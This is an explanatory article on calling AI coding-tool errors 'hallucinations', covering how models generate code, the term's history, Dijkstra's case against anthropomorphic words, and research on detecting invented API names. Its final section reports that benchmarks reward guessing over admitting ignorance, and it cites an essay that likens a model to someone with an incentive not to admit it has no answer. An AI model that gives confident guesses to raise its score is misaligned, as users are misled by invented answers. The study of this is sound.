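# Whether AI coding tools "hallucinate", and the dispute over human words for model errors

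## How software errors came to be called hallucinations

An AI coding tool is a program that writes, changes or explains computer code on request. When such a tool calls a function that does not exist, or confidently describes a fault that is not there, people sometimes say that it "hallucinated". A hallucination, in this sense, is plausible output from a language model that is false or refers to something that does not exist, though writers disagree about how broadly the word applies. Some software engineers, philosophers and linguists want to stop using the word. They object to its anthropomorphism, which means describing or treating something nonhuman as if it had human traits such as beliefs, intentions or perceptions. They also say the word obscures what went wrong. Others find it useful, or would keep a metaphor but choose a better one.

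It is hard to judge the objection without knowing what the program does when it produces a line of code.

### How a language model writes code

An AI coding tool uses a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and code to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed the procedure on a model small enough to follow by hand. Its only tokens are the letters h, e, l and o, and its training text is the word "hello". After the letter h, the network scores the candidates for the next letter, giving h 1.0, e 2.2, l −3.0 and o 4.1. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all four exponentials. This gives o about 84% and e only 12.5%. The next letter in the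 training text is e, so the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights slightly, raising the score for e to perhaps 2.3 and lowering the scores for the wrong letters a little. The procedure repeats this correction at every letter, many times over.

To write new text, the program does the same calculation without the correction. It draws one letter at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and calculates again from the longer text. Today's coding models are far larger than Karpathy's and have a different internal design. Their developers also train them in further stages. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages as practice on worked instructions followed by adjustment to human preferences. The models still produce one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities.

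Nothing in that loop compares the text with the outside world. Many tools now add this check as a separate step, by running the code or searching the documentation. The lack of a built-in check matters for programming because most programs use code that other people wrote, and they must match its names exactly. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, with their names and parameters, that a piece of software offers to other programs. A package is a reusable bundle of code, and a registry is the public store from which programmers install packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

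Python, for instance, comes with a module named `json` for reading a common data format. Its API includes `json.load`, which reads from an open file, and `json.loads`, which reads from a string of text. Suppose a coding tool writes this:

```python
settings = json.load_file("settings.json")
```

The line is grammatical Python, and any programmer can guess its purpose. But the `json` module has no `load_file` function, so when the line runs, Python stops with an error message that gives the missing name.

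Now suppose the tool explains a function that does exist. Python's `sorted(names)` returns a new list in alphabetical order and leaves `names` unchanged, but the tool wrongly explains that it rearranges `names` itself. The code runs without an error message, and a programmer who trusted the explanation carries on with an unsorted list.

A model produces false sentences and calls to nonexistent functions by the same process that produces its correct output. People call both hallucinations, although Python reports an error when it runs a call to a nonexistent function and cannot detect a false sentence.

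### Fingerprints and faces

The word is much older than chatbots. Ben Zimmer, a linguist who writes for *The Wall Street Journal*, traced it to Karpathy's 2015 post and a 2018 conference paper by researchers working with Google. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, looked further back and found that computer scientists had coined it more than once, with one usage developing in text processing and another in work on images.

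The oldest use that Pearson quotes is from John Tait's 1982 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, about a program that condenses short texts using stored predictions about their likely contents. The thesis criticises an earlier program, FRUMP, for the "hallucination of matches", because FRUMP in effect read the input as a text that fitted its expectations, whatever the input actually said. Tait objected most to the lack of any warning, and programmers now make much the same complaint about coding tools. The thesis argues that a system is not robust if it produces a complete misanalysis and gives no sign of difficulty, and that it would probably be better for it to produce no analysis.

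In image processing, "hallucination" meant something that engineers wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to design a neural network that would remove noise from fingerprint images, such as the holes that sweat pores leave in ridges and false bridges between ridges. Mjolsness planned to start with a network that turns random input into clean fingerprint-like patterns, then modify it so that a real, noisy print would yield a similar but clean one. Mjolsness called the first stage "hallucination". The comparison to human hallucination is fairly exact, since the network produces these patterns with no fingerprint in the input.

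The best-known example of this positive sense is *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 1999). Its algorithm enlarges small pictures of faces, like those recorded by surveillance cameras, using what it has learned from a collection of sharp portraits. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", Baker and Kanade wrote, describing the method at its best. The conference version (Baker and Kanade, 2000) turned a few images of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128, with eyes and lips that closely resembled those of the original face. The algorithm worked only on faces, and on miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary interpolation.

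Tait's thesis does not fit the order of events in *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), where, broadly, the word begins in computer vision as the name of an asset and later becomes the name of an error. The positive sense also had more in common with the negative one than it first appears. Baker and Kanade pointed out that their enlargement adds no new information, and also that a person trying to recognise a face would be "much more confident" when looking at the enlarged picture. People now complain about much the same thing in chatbots, which produce convincing detail with little evidence behind it and make readers more confident as a result.

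### Translation, summaries and chatbots

Karpathy's post used the word in passing. A model trained on Wikipedia articles had generated a link to a Yahoo page in the middle of garbled text about politics. Karpathy wrote that the page did not exist and that the model had "just hallucinated it". Nearly everything in the sample was invented, but the link probably stood out because a link is supposed to lead somewhere.

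Researchers in machine translation used the word more strictly. Neural translation systems, which replaced an older statistical kind in the 2010s, write fluently, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, notes that fluent output can misinform a user when it is wrong. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, defined hallucinated translations as "fluent sentences but barely related to source inputs". They listed inadequate translations and wrongly translated names as separate, milder problems. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) likewise reserved the word for "extremely pathological translations" with content unfaithful to the source. The study collected 3,415 human annotations covering hallucinations and other faults.

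In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) used the human word but still looked for technical causes. They studied two kinds of failure. In the first, a disturbance to the source sentence causes an unrelated translation, which they explained with a theory about how networks handle rare training examples. In the second, the source is undisturbed, but the output either loses its meaning entirely or repeats the same phrase. They reproduced both the unrelated and the repetitive outputs of this second kind by adding particular types of noise to the training data. Their work is some evidence against the charge that the word hides what went wrong, at least among specialists who have a narrow definition of it, which newspaper readers do not have.

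Researchers studying automatic summaries compared the output with the source document, much as a translation is compared with its source sentence. In a 2020 paper on summarisation, Joshua Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what the document contains, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not support. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true, as when a summary correctly gives the year of an election but the article never mentions the year.

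Chatbots often answer without a source document. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned that the system was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". Under this definition, the correct election year would not be a hallucination. Meta's definition depends on truth about the world rather than faithfulness to a text, and it adds confidence, a trait that people ordinarily ascribe to a speaker. In November 2022 the company published Galactica, a language model for science, with a warning that language models are "prone to hallucinate text", and withdrew it two days later. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month.

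The word then spread beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023 and found 333 that define AI hallucination. The definitions were inconsistent, and some contradicted each other. They found hardly any such papers outside computer science from before ChatGPT. In November 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year, having added a sense for artificial intelligence that produces false information. That definition doesn't require a source text or a confident tone.

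Some critics see a motive in the choice of word. The writer Naomi Klein argued that the builders and promoters of generative AI settled on a term that let them admit their machines' errors while feeding the industry's favourite myths about them. Pearson distrusted the argument because it was so satisfying. People working on fingerprints and text summaries were using the word in the 1980s, before there were chatbots to sell, so marketing cannot explain its origin, though it may help explain why the word stuck.

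### The word reaches code

Karpathy's post also contains an early example of a neural network writing software. Karpathy trained several models on 474 megabytes of C code from the Linux project, and they produced pages of convincing-looking functions with very few syntax errors. However, the code often used what Karpathy called "undefined variables". An undefined variable is much the same defect as a link to a nonexistent page, since both are names that refer to nothing. Karpathy described the link as "hallucinated" but used the ordinary programming term for the variables, presumably because one already existed.

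Six years later, the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, still used the ordinary term. It described the fault as calls to undefined functions, so a programmer could tell which check had failed.

By 2025 the vocabulary had changed, and research on code hallucination had its own benchmarks, such as CodeHaluEval and HalluCode. Papers purely about code were still so few that Gao and colleagues widened their survey to include reviews of hallucination in ordinary language. They define code as hallucinated when its syntax is valid but its meaning is wrong, it cannot run, or it does not match what the user asked for. This definition covers a call to an undefined function, which will not execute. On a plain reading, it also covers a loop that stops one step early, which programmers have always called a bug. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that only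 hallucinations "involve confident yet unfounded generation". That distinction helps with prose, where a writer can include or omit "probably", but a line of code doesn't mark confidence this way, and a call to the nonexistent `json.load_file` looks no less certain than a call to the real `json.load`.

The term was later used far more broadly than it had been in translation. Yan and colleagues counted one wrong name in a translation as a lesser fault than hallucination. A program that does everything its user asked for, apart from one wrong function name, has a similar fault, so by their standard the missing `load_file` would probably not have been a hallucination.

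Hallucination has hundreds of definitions, so choosing one will not settle whether the word suits a given error. It is more useful to ask what happened in the program, what the word suggests happened, and what a reader would do differently under another description. With `load_file`, the model generated a plausible name and nothing checked it against the module's API. In medicine a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, and Ji and colleagues appealed to that sense when they defended the term. Applied here, it suggests that the tool inspected the `json` module and saw a function that was not there, but the tool inspected nothing. Someone who reads "undefined function" will look up the module's documentation, while someone who reads "hallucination" may do the same, or may put the error down to a passing lapse and ask the tool again. The false account of `sorted` is harder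 to name because programming has no established term for it. "False statement about what `sorted` does" is clumsy, but it would lead a programmer to run the function and look at the list.

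## Dijkstra on "bug" and Kang and Shaw on "hallucination"

Programmers were arguing about what to call their own mistakes long before language models wrote code. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist at the University of Texas, proposed replacing the word "bug" with "error".

### "Almost correct" or "wrong"

Dijkstra proposed replacing "bug" with "error" mainly to put the blame on the programmer. "Bug" suggests a creature that crept into the program while the programmer was looking elsewhere. Dijkstra called this "intellectually dishonest", because the programmer made the fault. He also expected that people who called a program with one bug "almost correct" would call it simply wrong once they described the bug as an error.

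That judgement depends on a difference between computers and older machines. Pressing a pencil a little harder makes the line a little thicker, and a hammer that suits the smallest and largest nails will suit the sizes in between. In a program, however, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, so a program with a small fault in its text need not be close to one that works. For example, deleting the five characters `_file` from the faulty line `json.load_file("settings.json")` leaves a call to a real function, but the line still fails because `json.load` needs an open file and gets only a file's name.

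### Dijkstra's case against human words

"Bug" compares an error to an insect, not a person, but Dijkstra also wanted to ban human terms for programs and equipment. He suggested that university departments fine offenders: a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for faculty. In *On Webster, Users, Bugs and Aristotle* (1982, drafted in 1977), he had already blamed the mathematician John von Neumann for bringing human terms into computing, and compared the field to astronomy before it separated from astrology. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he listed programs that people described as "trying", "wanting", "believing" and "knowing", and judged anthropomorphism the worst of computing's misleading analogies.

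His main reason was technical. People live in time, so a programmer who thinks of a program as a person will imagine it doing one thing after another. Dijkstra called this operational reasoning and thought it hopeless, since a program can run in far more ways than anyone can follow. His 1988 talk illustrates the alternative with a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8-by-8 board. If the board is coloured like a chessboard, each domino covers one black square and one white. The removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work and there is no need to try any. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about the text of a program in the same way, and to prove that every possible run meets the specification, an exact statement of what the program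 must do.

Dijkstra (1985), in *On anthropomorphism in science*, gave a more general reason: people who use human words cannot control which human associations the words bring. He told a comic history of physics in which a stone falls because it wants to reach the centre of the earth, and a heavier stone wants this more. When Galileo finds that heavy stones fall no faster, the theorist adds that they are also lazier. Anyone can adjust a stone's wants to fit any result, so the wants explain nothing. Dijkstra also gave an example from computing. A group of computing scientists, he said, wasted several years on a distinction between the "obligations" of a component's surroundings and the "responsibilities" of the component. This example is weaker because he did not name the group and took it for granted that the words had misled them.

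These two reasons apply differently to coding tools. The code that a tool writes is an ordinary program, so a programmer can still try to prove things about it from its text. But nobody has an exact specification of what the language model behind the tool should write for every request, so people learn about the model largely by running it, which is the kind of reasoning Dijkstra wanted to avoid. His warning about stray associations applies fully to the model, because "hallucination" suggests perception, illness and a passing episode, even if the speaker intends none of these.

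### The footnote by Kang and Shaw

Eunsuk Kang and Mary Shaw, who study software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, object to "hallucination" much as Dijkstra objected to "bug". Their 2024 paper, *tl;dr*, argues that generative AI will not make software engineering obsolete. In a footnote, they call it "appalling" that describing the technology's errors as "hallucinations" has become fashionable. They write that the word anthropomorphises the software and "spins actual errors as somehow being idiosyncratic quirks of the system".

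The footnote claims that "hallucination" is anthropomorphic and, separately, that it excuses errors as quirks. Saying that a coding tool "lied", or borrowing the philosophers' term "bullshit", uses human language but excuses nothing, while calling the same output a "glitch" avoids human language and excuses a good deal. Kang and Shaw are right that the word is anthropomorphic, at least in origin, though they leave it to others to explain what harm this does. Their claim about quirks concerns what people take the word to mean, and they cite no evidence for it. It also has to be consistent with the rest of their essay, where they are surprisingly relaxed about correctness.

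Software engineers have traditionally called a program correct when it matches a formal specification. Kang and Shaw explain that a generative model is meant to produce output sufficiently similar to its training data, but nobody can say exactly how similar is sufficient. If developers could, they would not need the model. Kang and Shaw conclude that "strict correctness is not a reasonable goal" for AI results. They recommend asking whether software is fit for its purpose, and demanding more proof when failure would be serious and people supervise the software loosely. This raises the question of how such a system's output could ever be "objectively incorrect", as it sometimes is according to the footnote.

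A line of code can be objectively wrong because it has to meet standards that do not come from the model. Python's documentation specifies which functions the `json` module has, even though nobody can specify the right output for every request. `json.load_file` is not one of those functions, so the call to it is wrong whatever the user wanted. The claim that `sorted` rearranges the original list is objectively wrong too.

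Other errors depend on the request. Consider this line:

```python
total = sum(range(1, 10))
```

Python's `range(1, 10)` includes 1 and leaves out 10, so the total is 45. The line is correct if the user asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 9, but wrong if the user asked for 1 to 10 inclusive, which is 55. If the user asked for the numbers "up to 10", only the user can settle whether to include 10, not any documentation, and the user may not have thought about it. Kang and Shaw expect requests in ordinary language to become the main way of writing software, which would make such cases common. They say that developers will need ways to check code against intentions that nobody has written down precisely.

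So the complaint about quirks is strong for `load_file` and much weaker for the sum. Calling 45 a hallucination could mislead in the opposite direction, by blaming the model for an ambiguity in the request.

Code can also be wrong and still useful. Kang and Shaw describe an experienced programmer who accepts half of the coding tool Copilot's suggestions unchanged and another 20% with edits, and finds the other 30% wrong or irrelevant. Dijkstra would presumably have called a suggestion wrong if it contained a single mistake. By Kang and Shaw's standard, such a suggestion may be good enough as a draft that somebody will check.

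Elsewhere in the essay, Kang and Shaw mention "a hallucinated package name" without comment, and they call ordinary programming errors "bugs". Few programmers now think of an insect when they hear "bug", and "hallucination" may lose its medical associations in the same way. That would only partly satisfy Dijkstra, since people still say that a program works apart from a few bugs.

### Who made the model's error?

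Dijkstra could blame "the programmer" because he had in mind a person who wrote the faulty line and could have written a better one. That was often too simple even before coding tools. Kang and Shaw recall Lufthansa Flight 2904, which ran off the end of a runway in 1993, killing two people and injuring 56. Investigators traced the accident partly to an assumption in the software about how fast the wheels would turn on the ground, which failed when the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. The same failure could have happened even if a programmer had implemented the design perfectly. Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to poor understanding of requirements and usability problems.

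With a coding tool, no person typed `json.load_file`, but any of three parties might have prevented the damage. The model's developer chose the training data and procedure. The tool's vendor, which may be a different company, decided whether the tool would run the code or look up the function before showing the code to anyone. The user wrote the request and decided what to do with the answer.

The vendor's and user's shares of the blame depend on the error. The vendor can have the tool check function names against the installed module, and if it doesn't, it bears much of the responsibility for `load_file`. It bears less for the sum of 45, because the tool can't look up what a user meant by "up to 10". The user's share grows with the stakes. Running an unread line once on a laptop is a small risk, and Python will raise an error for the missing function, but putting unread code into a medical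 device is negligent no matter who trained the model.

Kang and Shaw's comparison with older kinds of engineering supports the same conclusion. Civil engineers know that materials vary, so they design in a safety margin. Software engineers likewise build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding redundancy and checks. On this view, a model is a component known to generate false names sometimes, and whoever builds a product from it must allow for that. Users can't claim to be unaware of the problem either. In a 2024 survey that Kang and Shaw cite, more than 60% of developers were using AI tools, and 66% did not trust the output.

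Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, within limits that people set. They chose it to acknowledge the system's autonomy without assuming that the system is morally responsible. Responsibility then stays with people, but how to divide it among them remains open.

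Dijkstra's concern about blame therefore applies to coding tools, but his remedy works less well. In a handwritten program, "error" implies a person who erred. "The model made an error" and "the model hallucinated" both put the model in that person's place, and a company could use either sentence to avoid blame. To put the blame on people, as Dijkstra wanted, a programmer would have to write something like "the vendor did not check function names, and I accepted the line without running it".

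### In defence of human words

Many programmers have never accepted Dijkstra's ban. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defends them in its chapter *Anthropomorphization*. It reports that hackers, in the old sense of expert and enthusiastic programmers, constantly say that a program "got confused" or that two circuit cards are fighting. It denies that this is naive, because most hackers think that people are machines too, so their way of talking expresses "a mechanistic view of human behavior" and not a mystical view of programs. On this view, saying that a program wants to go into an infinite loop is no more absurd than saying that a person wants chocolate. The chapter even defends saying that a stone wants to reach the centre of the earth.

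This answers the charge of superstition but not Dijkstra's joke about the lazy stone, because a desire that fits every result explains nothing, even if human desires are entirely mechanical.

There is some evidence that experts can use human words without confusing themselves. Wheeler (2013) described research on people learning to program, including an analysis of six replications of an experiment. Success depended on understanding that computers are "mindlessly consistent". Wheeler noted that good programmers know this, but many use human language anyway. This does not show that the language is safe for beginners. A language model is also less consistent than the programs in that research, since it can give different answers to the same request.

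The Jargon File also addresses blame, arguing that a programmer who says "it got confused" is stepping back to look at the fault calmly, not dodging responsibility. Its reasoning is that code carries out its author's intentions, including muddled ones, so confused code means a confused programmer. This is a good answer to Dijkstra for handwritten code, but it doesn't help with `load_file`, because the user who complains that the tool hallucinated did not write the model and may have known exactly what the program should do.

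The chapter also suggests that human words can express humility about complex behaviour that arises from simple rules. This reason fits language models better. Their developers wrote the training procedure but did not choose the model's internal weights individually, and cannot fully explain what those weights do. But "hallucination" is an odd word for admitting ignorance because it sounds like a diagnosis.

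In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when the word conveys the same thing about the machine as it would about a human being. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Partly to provoke his critics, McCarthy applied this to a thermostat. He said it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and that its goal is for the room to be OK. He granted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it.

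McCarthy's more practical example was a time-sharing system, a program that lets many people use one computer. If it won't run a user's program, it may believe that the user doesn't want to run, has just run, has used up a quota, or needs something unavailable. A maintainer can often test these possibilities while knowing surprisingly little about the system's code. McCarthy tried the method at home when the upstairs rooms were too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat falsely believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat falsely believed that the water was. Neither did, but human language had given him sensible things to check. A plumber found a stuck valve, so in McCarthy's words a controller had "tried" to stop the hot water and "couldn't".

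"Hallucination" fails McCarthy's test of legitimacy because it implies perception, and the tool that wrote `json.load_file` perceived nothing. "False belief" may pass, depending on how the tool behaves. You would expect a colleague who believed that the `json` module had a `load_file` function to use it repeatedly, include it when listing the module's functions, and stop using it after reading the documentation. If the tool does all this, "believes" gives the same information about the tool as about the colleague. If it writes `load_file` once and the correct code the next time, the word is misleading. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a programmer can accept "believes" and still reject "hallucinates".

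The philosopher Daniel Dennett was less concerned with whether such words are true than with how to predict what a machine will do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, the player works from the machine's electrical state and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the player works from its program and assumes that it runs as designed. In the intentional stance, the player works out which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information. Dennett thought the intentional stance was the only practical way to predict the best chess computers of 1971.

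He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. The player could call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. Defenders of human words can take this to mean the words are harmless shorthand, and critics can reply that, if so, programmers lose nothing by giving them up.

Dennett's argument gives less support to "hallucination" in particular. The intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed, and Dennett warned that its predictions fail where the design is weak. A rational programmer who knew the `json` module would not call `load_file`. You can explain a tool's call to it by supposing that the tool has false information, which returns to McCarthy's idea of false belief. Or you can stop treating the tool as rational, as Dennett said people do when someone becomes too unpredictable, and look at how it works. He recommended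 the intentional stance for a machine's opponent and the design stance for someone redesigning the machine. A person trying to stop a coding tool from calling missing functions is closer to the redesigner.

Some writers still prefer the intentional stance for language models. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *the intentional stance llms edition*, calls it the best available tool for explaining their behaviour. Another, *tools agents and sycophantic things*, explains an invented citation in two ways. In human terms, the model is guessing, like a person who has no good answer and an incentive not to admit it. In design terms, similar answers reduced the model's errors during training, so it now gives a high probability to text that resembles what it has seen before.

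### One missing function, described three ways

The choice of description matters most when it changes what a programmer does. Suppose a program must read settings files in five places, and the programmer asks the tool for each piece of code in a fresh conversation. One answer contains `json.load_file`.

| What the programmer says | What the programmer expects | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool hallucinated" | A passing lapse | Ask again |
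| "The tool believes that `load_file` exists" | The same mistake every time | Show it the documentation |
| "The model gave `load_file` a high probability, and nothing checked the name" | The mistake in some answers and not others, at a steady rate | Compare every function name with the module |

If the model writes `load_file` 30% of the time and correct code the other 70%, the programmer who asks again will probably get working code, which makes the mistake look like a passing lapse. But there is about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of five answers calls the missing function. The programmer who expects the same mistake every time is also wrong, since on average it appears in one or two of the five.

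If the model instead writes `load_file` 99% of the time, the chance of getting it in all five answers is about 95%. "Believes" is then a good summary, and asking again is nearly useless. At either rate, checking the code against the module shows that the function is missing.

The mechanical description also gives a reason to delete the faulty line before asking again in the same conversation, because a `load_file` left in the text the model works from may make it more likely to produce another. Someone who thinks of the error as a passing lapse has no reason to expect this.

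Human language does have one practical advantage here, because most users cannot see the model's probabilities. McCarthy thought mental terms were most useful for systems whose structure people understand very incompletely, and nearly everyone who uses a commercial coding tool understands it that incompletely. A user who wonders whether the tool "believes" that `load_file` exists can ask it several times to list the functions in the `json` module. If `load_file` appears every time, showing the tool the documentation is a sensible next step. If it appears only sometimes, the user knows not to trust one good answer.

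## A function that does not exist

`json.load_file` is a made-up example, but language models make the same kind of mistake in real programming tasks. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, asked models to replace outdated functions in code for Android, Google's operating system for phones. One case concerns the line that tells a media player what kind of sound it is about to play. The old version needs only a number, to which Android gives a name:

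```java
player.setAudioStreamType(AudioManager.STREAM_MUSIC);
```

Android's developers have deprecated this function, which means that they advise programmers to stop using it. Its replacement, `setAudioAttributes`, needs an `AudioAttributes` object, which the programmer assembles with a helper called a builder:

```java
player.setAudioAttributes(
    new AudioAttributes.Builder()
        .setUsage(AudioAttributes.USAGE_MEDIA)
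        .setContentType(AudioAttributes.CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC)
        .build());
```

The model's patch used the right replacement but built the object incorrectly. It called `setStreamType` on the builder, which has no function of that name, and it used a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that does not exist. Either mistake would have stopped the compiler, which translates Java code into a form a phone can run.

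Both names are easy to believe. The old function has "StreamType" in its name, and the real constants start with `CONTENT_TYPE_`. The builder also has a real function called `setLegacyStreamType`.

### Checking names against the documentation

Tileria and colleagues use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a name in the code that does not appear in the API's documentation. They sort these names by what a checker has to work out to find them.

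Tileria and colleagues call `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` a phantom symbol, meaning a constant, class or free-standing function that exists nowhere in the API. One search through a list is enough to detect it. Functions that belong to an object are harder to check, because the same name can be right on one object and wrong on another. They call `setStreamType` a misplaced member because, by their account, it belongs to an older class, `AudioManager`. An invented member, such as `setStreamKind` would be, belongs to no class.

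Their tool, the Hallucination Inspector, turns the official specification that comes with Android's development kit into a table of every class with its constants and functions, including inherited ones. It checks a chain of calls from left to right. `new AudioAttributes.Builder()` produces a builder, so the tool looks for the next function, `setUsage`, in the builder's list. `setUsage` is there and also returns a builder, so the tool checks the following function against the same list. When it reaches `setStreamType`, it finds no entry and reports an error. The tool never compiles or runs the code, so it can check a fragment of a program.

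The researchers tested two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, on 51 Android replacements. The prompt named the new function, so the models only had to write the surrounding code. Qwen2.5 got 32 of the 51 wrong, and 26 of those answers contained at least one nonexistent name. Codestral got 36 wrong, 21 of them with at least one nonexistent name. Misplaced and invented members outnumbered phantom symbols by about two to one.

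The Inspector raised no false alarms. It found 73% of Qwen2.5's hallucinations and 90% of Codestral's. GPT-5-mini, a language model that the researchers used to judge the same patches, found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its alarms were false. CodeBLEU, a common automatic score of how closely code resembles a correct answer, did not help, because one wrong name barely changes the resemblance even though it is enough to make compilation fail. Qwen2.5's patches had a median score of 0.84 with nonexistent names in them and 0.83 without.

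The study used only 51 examples and two models well behind current ones, so its failure rates matter less than what the method can and cannot find. The Inspector missed some invented functions that shared a name with a real one but took different parameters. By design, it also ignores real names used in the wrong place. Tileria and colleagues make this mistake themselves in the paper, though few people would say they hallucinated. They suggest repairing the patch by giving `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` to `setUsage`, but that constant is meant for `setContentType`. The compiler would accept their version because Android stores both kinds of constant as whole numbers. The number for music content is 2, which means a voice call in `setUsage`.

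### Rare, new and private functions

A model is more likely to get a function's name wrong if the function rarely appeared in its training text. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, built a test that records how often each API occurs in public code. Only 38.58% of GPT-4o's calls to rare APIs were valid. Giving the model documentation raised this to 47.94%. But on common APIs, the share of valid calls fell by 39 percentage points when the search step fetched poorly matching documentation. Jain and colleagues got better results overall by fetching documentation only when a name was missing from an index of real APIs or when the model gave its own output a low probability.

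Newly changed functions are a special case of rare ones, in which the training text contains plenty of examples of the old version. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023, too late for the 11 models they tested to have learned them. They put a short description of each change in the prompt and asked for code that used it. About three quarters of the answers adopted the change at least in part, and of those only 42.55% ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, the share that ran rose to 66.36%. Telling the model to reason first, or to check its code against the documentation afterwards, added about 11 points.

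Some of these failures were calls to invented functions, but others were calls to functions that used to exist. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, once offered `scipy.histogram` and now directs programmers to `numpy.histogram`. A model that writes `scipy.histogram` is repeating a name that was once correct, not making one up. Programmers who learned SciPy years ago make the same mistake.

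Private code is the extreme case, because a company's internal functions don't appear in public training text. Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told *Communications of the ACM* for its article "Nonsense and Malicious Packages" that this makes hallucinations much more likely.

Programmers' naming habits, rather than a lack of examples, explain why the invented names are so plausible. Many Python functions start with `load_` or end with `_file`, so a model can assemble a likely name from familiar parts without having seen the whole. Programmers do this too, when they type a probable name and see whether it works. Because invented names resemble real ones, they make good search queries. When a model invents a function, Pradel and Aryaz Eghbali's tool De-Hallucinator searches the project for real functions with similar names, adds them to the prompt and prompts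 the model again.

### Why models answer instead of declining

When a model's training leaves a gap, it could write that it does not know the function, but it often guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical account of why. Its first result concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and holds even if every sentence in that text is true.

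They compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half of the candidate answers are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors, and the task is to label each "valid" or "error". Any language model can take this test: label a candidate valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

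error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model writes something false. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing the share of its output that lies above the cutoff with the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose that each request has 100 plausible function names, of which one is real. If the model mislabels 15% of candidates and δ is 0.03, it will write a nonexistent name at least 2 × 0.15 − 1/99 − 0.03 of the time, or about 26%. The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. The 99 wrong names share half of the test, so each makes up 1/198 of it. But the model mislabels a wrong name as valid only if it would write that name more than 1/99 of the time, which is twice as much. Giving the real name too low a probability adds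 about as much to the error rate, because the missing probability goes to other names, nearly all of which are wrong.

The mislabelling rate depends on the kind of fact. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model should rarely misspell a word, because spelling has patterns and the text repeats them constantly. Function names fall in between. Naming conventions narrow the choice, but a model can't infer from them that Python's designers chose `load` over `load_file`.

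Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues do not think the errors are inevitable, since a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. They blame the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but not lower it. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which asks for a change to real software and checks whether it passes the project's own tests.

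Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so it should say "I don't know". With a 90% chance, it would gain 0.6 on average, so it should guess. Under ordinary marking, it should guess in both cases, and even with a 1% chance.

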